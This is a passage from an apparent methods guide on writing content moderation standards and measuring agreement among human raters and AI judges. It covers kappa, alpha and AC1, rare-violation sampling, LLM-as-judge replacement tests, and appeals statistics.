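Deleting those rules would be rash, because some cover rare cases and a model can use a rule without mentioning it in a short explanation. The citations are more useful for finding conflicts between rules. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness while Qwen cited the exceptions. This suggests the policy didn't make clear enough which should take precedence.

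Typical examples of each violation worked best, while the past violations most similar to the post being judged made models flag too many posts. This over-flagging probably happened because Majumdar and colleagues drew the similar examples only from posts that Bluesky had moderated, so a borderline post appeared beside dozens of similar violations and ten dissimilar harmless posts. Adding examples also slowed Gemma down by a factor of about 6.5.

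Similar cases can work well if the collection includes harmless ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a system at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that decides entirely by precedent. They tested it on posts that stir up hostility between men and women, which the platform sorts into four levels of risk, including "safe". The system works as follows:

1. A model extracts the riskiest phrases from a post and summarises its main claim, topic and style.
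2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 that expert moderators have labelled.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs from case to case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, a person decides.

When the policy changes, the team relabels the affected cases and leaves the models unchanged. Lu, Li and colleagues tested this with a policy change that altered the correct label for a fifth of the posts.

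| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by precedent | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

Precision is the share of a system's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. Both are averaged here over the four levels. The second system's decline is unsurprising, because it apparently wasn't retrained on the new labels. Updating the precedent system required new labels for about 8,000 cases, if its library changed at the same rate as the rest of the data.

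A system like this largely copies the labels of the most similar examples. Mishra and colleagues found the same when they gave a language model such examples. Its accuracy improved greatly on two of three tasks, but taking the most common label among those examples, without using the language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

That is a weakness for harassment, because the newspaper report contains the sentence that makes the original message a violation, so the past cases most similar to it may well be threats. Lu, Li and colleagues advise keeping similar numbers of cases for each label and avoiding near-duplicates, which would otherwise outweigh the other cases. A harassment library would also need plenty of news reports, requests for advice and friendly neighbours. A written exclusion covers all the news reports in one sentence, so it makes sense to use rules for cases a drafter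 can foresee and past decisions for the rest.

### One text or two

Majumdar and colleagues counted about 26,000 words in Meta's content policy and about 3,000 in Bluesky's. Reading Meta's once at an ordinary speed would take nearly two hours.

People can keep very little of the document in mind at once. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that short-term memory holds about four units at a time. Raters can look things up, and experienced ones remember a good deal, but they will look for an exception only if they suspect it exists.

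Models can hold far more text, but they also miss more instructions as the number grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, to write texts that obeyed up to 160 rules at once, such as using or avoiding a certain word. With 80 rules, almost none of the answers obeyed them all. The models could still have followed most of the rules, since a model that followed each one 95% of the time would get all 80 right in fewer than 2% of its answers.

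Only a few of the rules in a content standard apply to any one item, which makes the standard easier to apply. Berlin and Swanda found that leading models and one smaller model applied their 300-line harassment document consistently, but the smallest GPT-5.4 model did not. A team that uses a small model to save money may therefore also need to give it a shorter document.

People and models also need different things from a document. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a case study on labelling disease names, notes that human raters learn much of what they need from feedback in training sessions, which never gets added to the written guidelines. A model has only the guidelines, so they have to include that knowledge. Willner and Chakrabarti admit that policies written their way can be so repetitive that people find them hard to read.

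Two wordings of a policy that seem equivalent to a person can also lead a model to different decisions. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini several versions of the same policy and had it label 2,115 requests for music playlists. The model was most accurate with a version that had headings and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. It was about 79% accurate whether the policy had altered punctuation or more concise phrasing, but it labeled some requests differently under those two versions. Tidying up a policy for human readers may therefore change how a model applies it.

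All this favours keeping one master document and deriving a short guide for raters from it. The master holds every definition, exclusion and ruling, and the models read it in full. The guide could look like the 160-word rule above, accompanied by a searchable file of rulings. Berlin and Swanda generate their labelling guidelines from the master and regenerate them whenever it changes, which should keep the texts consistent. Palla and colleagues also suggest logging every change to the wording and the reason for it.

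Berlin and Swanda gave their raters the full document, so we don't know whether raters do better with a short guide. A team can find out by having one group of raters label a hundred difficult items with its short guide and another group label the same items with its full document. If the two groups disagree on an item, the guide may have left out something that raters need.

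## Measuring agreement

To compare a short guide with the full document, or one rater with another, a team has to score how well two sets of labels agree. Several scores are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same labels when violations are rare.

Imagine that two raters, A and B, apply the harassment rule to the same 1,000 messages.

| | B flags it | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
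| A flags it | a = 20 | b = 10 |
| A doesn't | c = 10 | d = 960 |

### Four formulas

Percentage agreement is the share of items that both raters label the same way. If N is the total number of items:

P = (a + d) / N = 980 / 1,000 = 98%

Percent agreement is easy to explain, and it tells a supervisor how many items need a second look. But it doesn't account for agreement by chance. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) gives an example in which two coders each say "yes" to 90 of 100 items and agree on 82, about as many as we would expect if each had picked their 90 at random.

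Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement P with E, the agreement to expect if both raters flagged as many items as before but picked them at random. If r and s are the shares of items that A and B flag:

E = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − s)

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Here both raters flag 3% of the messages, so E is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.942. Kappa is then 0.038 / 0.058, or about 0.66. Kappa suits two raters who have both labelled every item.

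Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. For two raters and two possible labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a simpler form:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × m / (v × w)

In this version, n is the number of labels (2,000, because each message has two), m is the number of messages on which the raters differ (20), v is the number of "violates" labels (60) and w is the number of other labels (1,940). The answer is again 0.66.

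Alpha is more useful than kappa when a team has many raters who each label only some of the items. It excludes items with a single label and weights the rest in proportion to how many labels they have. Alpha can also handle ordered labels, such as mild, moderate and severe, by treating a disagreement between mild and severe as worse than one between mild and moderate. In one of Krippendorff's examples, where four observers use a five-point scale, alpha is 0.74 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.82 if smaller disagreements count for less.

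Positive agreement looks only at violations:

F = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 40 / 60 = 0.67

Positive agreement ignores the 960 messages that neither rater flagged. It equals the F1 score that either rater would get if the other's labels were the reference. B flags 20 of A's 30 violations, and 20 of B's 30 flags match A's, so B's recall and precision are both 0.67. Positive agreement works well when violations are rare and are what the team cares about. It misleads when a label is common, because two raters who each flagged 90% of messages at random would score about 0.90.

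### The base rate and the dispute over kappa

Now suppose both raters flag the same 490 messages, each flags 10 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 490. They still differ on 20 messages, so percentage agreement is still 98%, but kappa rises to 0.96 and positive agreement to 0.98. The raters now disagree about 20 of the 510 messages that anyone flagged, compared with 20 of 40 in the first table.

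Kappa depends on the base rate, the share of items that truly violate the standard, even when the raters' skill doesn't change. Gwet (2008) derived a formula for this dependence in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. The next table applies it to two raters who each label 95% of violations and 95% of harmless items correctly, with independent mistakes. The last column shows Gwet's agreement measure, AC1.

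| Base rate | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Gwet regards the fall in kappa as a fault in the formula. He argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess on only some items. So AC1 replaces E with a smaller correction, G. If f is the average share of items the two raters flag:

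G = 2 × f × (1 − f)

AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G)

G can never exceed 0.5, whereas E approaches 1 as violations become rarer. AC1 therefore stays high whenever percentage agreement is high.

In response to such complaints, Krippendorff argues that when nearly all the labels are the same, the data contain little information about whether raters can tell the categories apart, so a low score is a reasonable warning.

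For content standards, Krippendorff has the better argument. At a base rate of 1%, each of the raters in the table flags 5.9% of the messages, and about five in six of those flags are wrong, which matters to a team training a classifier on them. AC1 can also be high when raters never flag the same message. If two raters each flag 10 messages out of 1,000 with no overlap, AC1 is 0.98, while kappa is slightly below zero and positive agreement is zero. Something similar happens in Gwet's own example, where two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people but never agree that any one person lacks the trait they are looking for.

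Gwet is right, though, that the raters in the table have not become worse. A team shouldn't compare a kappa from a sample with many violations to one from a sample with few.

### Why 0.8 is only a convention

Lombard and colleagues found no established standard for an acceptable score. According to a review they cite of methodologists' rules of thumb, 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations, but there is wide disagreement about anything lower. Researchers often accept 0.70 in exploratory work.

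Another popular scale, by Landis and Koch, calls kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On their scale, agreement between the two raters in the last table is "almost perfect" at a base rate of 50% and "slight" at 1%. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values, so the bands don't fit AC1. A team that passes 0.8 only by switching from kappa to AC1 hasn't improved its raters' agreement.

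It makes more sense to judge the level of agreement by how the disagreements would affect users. With a positive agreement of 0.67, B would leave up a third of the messages that A removes. That may be tolerable if the penalty is a warning label, but probably not if it is a permanent ban.

### Sampling when violations are rare

At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten violations, which is too few to measure agreement precisely. Even in the first table, where the raters flagged 40 messages between them, the 95% interval for positive agreement runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

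A team can collect more violations by oversampling messages that look suspicious, then weighting the results to match the whole platform. In an invented example, a platform has a million messages and a crude keyword filter marks 20,000 as suspicious. Two raters label 500 of the marked messages and 500 of the rest. They shouldn't know whether a message was marked, since that would influence them.

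| | Both flag it | Only one flags it | Neither flags it | Messages each item stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 200 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 / 500 = 40 |
| Other | 1 | 4 | 495 | 980,000 / 500 = 1,960 |

Without weights, positive agreement is 0.79. To correct this figure, the team multiplies each count of items by the number of messages each item represents. Both raters would then flag 200 × 40 + 1 × 1,960 = 9,960 messages, and exactly one rater would flag 100 × 40 + 4 × 1,960 = 11,840. Positive agreement falls to 0.63. If the disagreements split evenly between the two raters, kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.62. The unweighted figures would apply to a platform where about a quarter of all messages are violations, which is not the case here.

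The weighted figure depends heavily on five messages from the second group, which account for 45% of the estimated flags. With two disagreements in that group instead of four, positive agreement would have been 0.72. The team should report an interval, which it can calculate by resampling. It draws 500 items at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the weighted score. After it has done this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If the interval is too wide to be useful, labelling more of the unsuspicious messages will probably narrow it most.

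### Which labels to compare

A single agreement score rarely shows what went wrong. Five comparisons narrow it down.

| Comparison | What poor agreement points to |
|---|---|
| Rater with rater | Unclear wording, or raters with different training |
| Rater with reference label | If one rater scores badly, a need for retraining; if all do, a missing ruling or a wrong reference label |
| Same rater, some weeks later | Tiredness, carelessness or guessing on borderline items |
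| Model with human | Knowledge that raters have but the document lacks, or a shortcut that one side takes |
| Model with model | Wording that allows two readings, or a model too weak to follow the document |

The third comparison helps a team interpret the first. If a rater changes 15% of their own labels after a month, two raters are unlikely to differ on much less than that, however clear the wording. Models need the same check, because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI judges give inconsistent scores when they rate the same material again. Before comparing two models, a team should run each one several times on the same material.

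When humans agree with one another and models agree with one another, but the two groups differ, the wording may be clear, and the disagreement may come from a habit or background knowledge that only one group has.

### When raters make the same mistake

Many teams have three raters label each item and keep the majority label. This works well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two raters are wrong or if all three are:

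3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three raters each mislabel 10% of items and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if their errors all come from misreading the same word in the standard, they mislabel the same items, and the majority label is wrong 10% of the time.

Most teams are probably somewhere in between. In the second column below, all the raters misread the standard in the same way on 5% of items, perhaps because they think "threat" includes threats quoted in the news. Their other mistakes are independent, and each rater is still wrong on 10% of items overall.

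| | All mistakes independent | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 91% |
| Wrong majority, three raters | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Wrong majority, five raters | 0.9% | 5.1% |

The second team scores higher on agreement, but its majority labels are wrong twice as often as the first team's. Adding raters barely reduces the error, because it cannot fall below 5%.

The problem is just as serious for panels of AI models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that when hidden factors influence several judges at once, the classical ways of combining votes remain worse than the best possible method, no matter how many judges vote. Its own method, which accounts for the dependence between judges, outperformed the classical ones on three real datasets. But no formula can recover the right label from votes if every judge has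 misread the same word. Someone who knows what the standard is for has to look for such mistakes by checking a sample of the items on which all the judges agreed.

### Testing whether a model can replace raters

A team that wants a model to take over some of the labelling often measures how well it matches the majority of human raters. That number is hard to interpret alone, because individual humans don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human instead:

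1. At least three people label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and so does the model.
2. The team sets one person aside. For each item, it counts how many of the remaining raters the model agrees with, and how many the absent person agrees with.
3. It calculates two shares: how often the model did at least as well as the person (M), and how often the person did at least as well as the model (H). Ties count towards both.
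4. The model beats that person if M is significantly greater than H − ε. The margin ε reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The team repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied between questions about the same material. For photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. So a team with separate labels for intent and content should test each label.

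When violations are rare, the basic test can pass a model that never flags anything. If three raters agree on every item and only one message in 100 is a violation, such a model has an M of 0.99. H is 1 and ε is 0.1, so M is well above the required H − ε of 0.9. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for uneven labels, and oversampling violations would also help.

A model can also score higher on this test by repeating the raters' mistakes. For category labels, Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority label. If the raters all treat quoted threats as violations, a model that applies the news exclusion correctly will lose marks. A team with carefully checked reference labels should also compare both the model and the raters with those labels.

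The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and picks, say, three human labels for each one. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and recalculates. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed panel needs an alpha of at least 0.67. The model passes if the mixed panel stays within this margin in at least 95% of the draws. Because alpha corrects for chance, a model that never flags anything should be much less likely to pass this test than the original.

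Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompts for each model, the pass rate rose to 47%, although choosing the prompt after seeing the results also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often sufficient for the test.

They recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that raters have little shared judgement for a model to preserve. If agreement on a content standard is 0.2 on a sample with plenty of violations, the team should rewrite the standard before replacing any raters with a model.

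### Items with more than one defensible label

All these calculations assume that two different labels can't both be right. But Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some texts are ambiguous, and that careful raters can therefore label them differently without either being wrong.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can distort a comparison between models and humans. Raters usually have to choose one label, even if they think two are reasonable. For the manager's harsh work review, perhaps four out of ten raters think only "no violation" is defensible, while six think either label is. If those six give the manager the benefit of the doubt, all ten will answer "no violation". A model that also treats both labels as defensible but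 errs on the side of caution will answer "violates". It will seem to disagree with all ten raters, even though six of them also think both labels are defensible.

Guerdan and colleagues' alternative works as follows:

1. Raters select every label they consider reasonable, which forms their "response set".
2. For each item, the team calculates the share of raters whose set includes "violates". For the work review, this is 60%.
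3. The model goes through the same process, and the team compares its shares with the humans' shares.
4. To turn the shares into decisions, the team chooses a cut-off. If it removes anything that at least half the raters could accept as a violation, the review comes down. Under forced choice, it would have stayed up.

The study tested its method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The standard approach, which relies on forced choices, sometimes selected a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one the study's method selected. In at least the first version of the study, response sets also defined good performance, which favours this method.

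The first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, uses online comments to show how much can depend on the missing information. The raters had made only forced choices, which don't show how many of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers had to assume a percentage. If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as the humans on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet matched the humans on 42% and Mistral Small on all of them. Mistral Small had apparently treated nearly every comment as toxic, which is right only if the humans would have accepted that label for almost all of them.

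An easy way to improve a yes-or-no question is to add a third option, "both are defensible". In simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a model as three ratings per item without it.

This option needs to be separate from "cannot decide", which the rewritten harassment rule reserves for items where an unseen message could change the answer. When both labels are defensible, more context won't necessarily help, because the standard may be unclear. Under prescriptive labelling, someone should rule on which label is correct, and raters should follow that ruling from then on. Without a ruling, a team that scores a classifier on such items should accept either label or leave the items out.

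## How far human moderators agree, and what improves it

When people label hate speech, their agreement ranges from barely better than chance to a kappa of nearly 0.8. The choice of posts and the amount of guidance raters receive each explain some of this range.

### From a definition to detailed guidelines

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a definition helps raters agree. The researchers showed 20 German tweets about refugees to 56 people. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 people, and the other 31 saw no definition. Agreement was very low in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the question, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. The researchers reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled 541 tweets themselves.

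The definition did affect what people wanted to ban. People who weren't shown the definition considered 40% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 18%. Among those who saw it, both figures were 33%. They seem to have accepted the definition as a rule about what to remove, while still disagreeing about which tweets it covered.

Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

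| What the group received | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people with a short definition fell back on their own opinions.

### Recent studies of platform content

Later studies with more realistic material have found lower agreement, even with trained raters. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using detailed rules and examples based on Twitter's policy. Their kappa was 0.50.

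This doesn't mean their guidelines were worse than those of Röttger and colleagues. Their raters had a third category to consider and had to separate attacks on a protected group from ordinary abuse. Hateful tweets were also rare, at about 0.3% of the total, which tends to lower kappa.

Agreement also varied by topic. Kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams across the eight languages, although raters gave the same label more than 97% of the time on both topics. Raters saw only the text of each tweet, which probably made scams harder to recognise.

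Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab raters judged each post twice, first by a summary of Facebook's standards and then by their own opinion. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 under the standards and 0.37 under their own opinions. Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the remaining disagreement, because the raters averaged 94% on test posts with obvious answers.

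High percentage agreement can hide substantial disagreement, as in the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues. Their two raters initially disagreed on only 31 of 1,000 random posts (97% agreement), but only 27 of the posts turned out to be violations, so disagreements outnumbered violations. The raters also disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Most disputes were over rude, intolerant or threatening content.

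### Clinicians rating chatbots

Professional expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four AI models, including GPT-5, to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

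The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers to suicidal users, where mistakes could be most dangerous, than about answers concerning ADHD.

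*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a similar result with more people. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning individual chatbot messages were, and the intraclass correlation was 0.31.

But clinicians can agree much better than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations and reached an overall reliability of 0.77. They judged whole conversations on one subject, suicide risk, while the psychiatrists had only isolated answers about many conditions. The studies differ in too many other ways to say how much this affected agreement.

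### Guidelines, categories and training

Detailed guidelines have the clearest experimental support of the possible improvements, because Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and gave each group the same posts. The experiment doesn't show which part of the guidelines helped or how long they need to be.

Evidence that fewer categories and more training improve agreement comes mainly from outside moderation. A 2011 meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul combined 96 studies in which people labelled word meanings or speech sounds. Agreement depended on, among other things, the number of categories, whether raters were trained and how intensively. The meta-analysis compared separate studies, so projects that trained raters more may also have given them better instructions.

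Reducing the number of categories can also make agreement look better without making raters more accurate. If a team merges "hateful" and "offensive", raters can no longer disagree about which of the two applies. That is fine if the platform treats both the same way, but a platform that removes only hateful posts still needs the distinction.

Training has to resolve the questions that divide raters. The psychiatrists' 90-minute session covered every scale and included practice ratings, yet two of them left with different ideas of what a good disclaimer was. The two Bluesky raters discussed each of their 31 disagreements on the random posts. They resolved 21, and a third person decided the other 10. The raters used the discussions to refine the guidelines, but we can't tell how much this helped, because most of the posts they labelled next were harder.

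Practice can help too. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025), the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third. Some of the weaker raters may have dropped out, so practice may not explain the whole gain.

### Do raters simply follow the AI?

A team can also show raters an AI model's suggestions. This raises agreement, but partly because everyone sees the same suggestion.

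For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Without help, a majority of raters chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When raters could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. When the screen highlighted the suggested labels in advance, the share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to 38%.

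The raters felt more confident but didn't work any faster. There were no independently checked labels, so some of the suggestions they accepted may have been better than their own first thoughts. But the assisted labels couldn't be used to test GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers hadn't changed.

The form of AI help affects how accurate raters are. Jain and colleagues compared raters who saw different parts of their AI fact-checker's work on statements where it had low confidence. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than unassisted raters when the AI's verdict was right (79% correct, compared with 71%) and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters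 when it was wrong.

By the third round, the quotations no longer helped the more practised raters, and seeing the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

Google has piloted a lighter form of help with its own moderators, using a model to highlight words that might break a policy. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) report that the share of violations moderators found rose by 9 percentage points and the share of their flags that were right rose by 11, while the work took about as long as before. However, the moderators had volunteered, and the study compared their work with the previous two weeks rather than with a separate group, so practice or an easier batch of posts could account for some of the gain.

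Rejecting a suggestion should also take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work.

For a harassment standard, it is probably safest for the AI to highlight the possible threat and leave the label blank. A team can check for over-reliance by including some items it knows the AI gets wrong. If assisted raters make more mistakes on those items than unassisted raters do, they are relying too much on the AI. Labels meant for testing a model should come from people who haven't seen its answers.

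### What successful appeals can show

Appeals provide evidence from real decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions don't bind the platform. In *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe reports that it received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Where it could review the content, it overturned about three-quarters of the platforms' decisions.

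Platforms also wrongly left a lot of content up. The EU appeals centre found rule breaches in 86% of more than 1,000 cases of reported scams that platforms had left online (EconoTimes, *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases*, 2026). Earlier that year, Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026) reported that the centre had found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases, and described recurring problems, including with hate speech and account suspensions.

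The share of all platform decisions that are wrong could be far lower than three-quarters, because people are more likely to dispute a decision if they think they can win, and most never dispute one at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform makes a million decisions and 2% are wrong. If 3% of the people affected by a wrong decision go to the centre, that produces 600 disputes. If one in 5,000 of the others does so, that adds about 200. The centre would then overturn about three-quarters of the decisions it reviewed, even though 98% of the platform's decisions were right.

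The platform could be wrong 20% of the time and still get the same result if a smaller share of the people affected appealed. We therefore can't work out the overall error rate from a reversal rate unless we also know how likely each group is to appeal.

Different ways of selecting cases can give opposite impressions. In the Google queue that Thomas and colleagues studied, moderators rejected about 90% of users' reports. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears only from users who persisted after a platform's decision, sided with the user in most of the cases it reviewed. Selection is an even bigger problem with Meta's Oversight Board, which chooses a few difficult or important cases from the appeals it receives, so its reversals are more useful for finding faults in a policy than for estimating how often moderators make mistakes.

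The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. Readers need to know which decisions the platform checked, and who checked them, to interpret these indicators. A platform that counts only successful appeals will miss wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

Random samples avoid this problem. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online after five months, and most of those would never have appeared in appeal statistics. But that figure doesn't give an error rate for human moderators either, because many of the tweets may never have reached a moderator. To measure that rate, a platform would have to draw a random sample of its moderators' decisions and have other people relabel the items without knowing the first result.

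### When disagreement is information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement mostly as something to reduce. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who developed the CrowdTruth approach, argue that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, which a single label hides. Barbara Plank similarly regards variation between people's labels as useful information.

Ratings can also depend on who the raters are. Jafari and colleagues note that demographic factors predicted disagreements about safety in DICES, a dataset of ratings of AI conversations. Research that Röttger and colleagues cite found that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate online comments as toxic. If a team keeps only the majority label, it may miss that a comment worries one group much more than others.

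Röttger and colleagues accept that such differences are real, but under prescriptive labelling they treat any disagreement as a mistake or a gap in the guidelines.

The psychiatrists' ratings of disclaimers are a good test of the two views. One scale measured how clearly an answer explained the AI's limitations. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of them a 2. In interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit statement that the model was an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

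Both psychiatrists applied a reasonable test consistently, so Aroyo and Welty's view fits the evidence well. Averaging a 4 and a 2 would produce a 3, which neither psychiatrist believed was right. The prescriptive view also fits, because the scale left open which test to use. A drafter could write, "Give a 4 or 5 only if the answer states that it comes from an AI and not a professional." A and C would then probably agree on nearly every answer, even if A disagreed with the rule.

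Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve the disagreement. They are probably right about what a chatbot should say, but they didn't test whether the psychiatrists could apply one agreed rule. They may also be wrong that C was consistently strict. C gave the highest scores on the harm scales, which they take to mean that C saw the most potential harm in the answers. But according to their description of the method, 5 is the best score on every scale, so C's high scores would mean that C saw the least harm.

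Some disagreements are harder to turn into a rule. A and C also differed by more than a point on empathy, and it is hard to think of a single sentence that would make an answer empathetic. For such questions, a team may do better to keep the spread of scores, or to ask people who have used such chatbots how the answers come across.

A team that keeps each rater's label and reasons can use the disagreements first to choose its rule and later to find wording that needs revising.

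### Who sets the rule, and whether it is applied evenly

Complaints about moderation often combine doubts about whether the right people chose the rule with doubts about whether moderators apply it equally to everyone. One of the deleted posts that Magdy and colleagues collected asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. None of the ten raters personally wanted it removed. Magdy and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have treated it as praise for someone involved in terrorism, which its standards prohibit, while the raters saw an ordinary prayer for a dead man.

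A ruling on whether such prayers count as praise would probably have made the raters agree with Facebook about what the standard requires, but it wouldn't have changed their view that the post should stay up. Across all the posts, 41% of the raters' judgements found a violation but only 29% favoured removal, so some raters were evidently willing to apply a standard they disagreed with.

Higher agreement therefore doesn't make a rule legitimate. If Arab users think Facebook's definition of praise is wrong, the company needs to consult them about it, and better training for moderators won't resolve their objection.

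Magdy and colleagues had no comparable posts from supporters of Israel and no raters from outside the Arab world, so their study can't show whether Facebook treated the two sides differently. Their sample also came from users who volunteered posts that Facebook had deleted, and 93% of those users considered the company highly biased.

To test for uneven treatment, a team could write pairs of posts that differ only in the group or person they mention, and give each version to different raters. For the harassment rule, one set of raters could see the manager's harsh work review with a man's name in it, and another set could see it with a woman's. If raters flag one version more often, they are applying the rule unevenly. An agreement score could fail to show this if the raters share a prejudice.

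## Using AI models to find unclear wording

A team can have several AI models apply a draft standard before human raters do, then use the items on which the models differ to find wording to fix. Models are quick enough to relabel the whole test set after every change, and the previous version doesn't influence their new labels.

### The revision loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Several models, preferably from different companies, label the same items using only the written standard.
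2. For each disagreement, someone finds the passage that the models read differently.
3. A person decides what the standard should require in such cases.
4. That person, or a model following their instructions, changes the text.
5. The models label the full test set again, to check that the change settled the disagreement without causing new ones.

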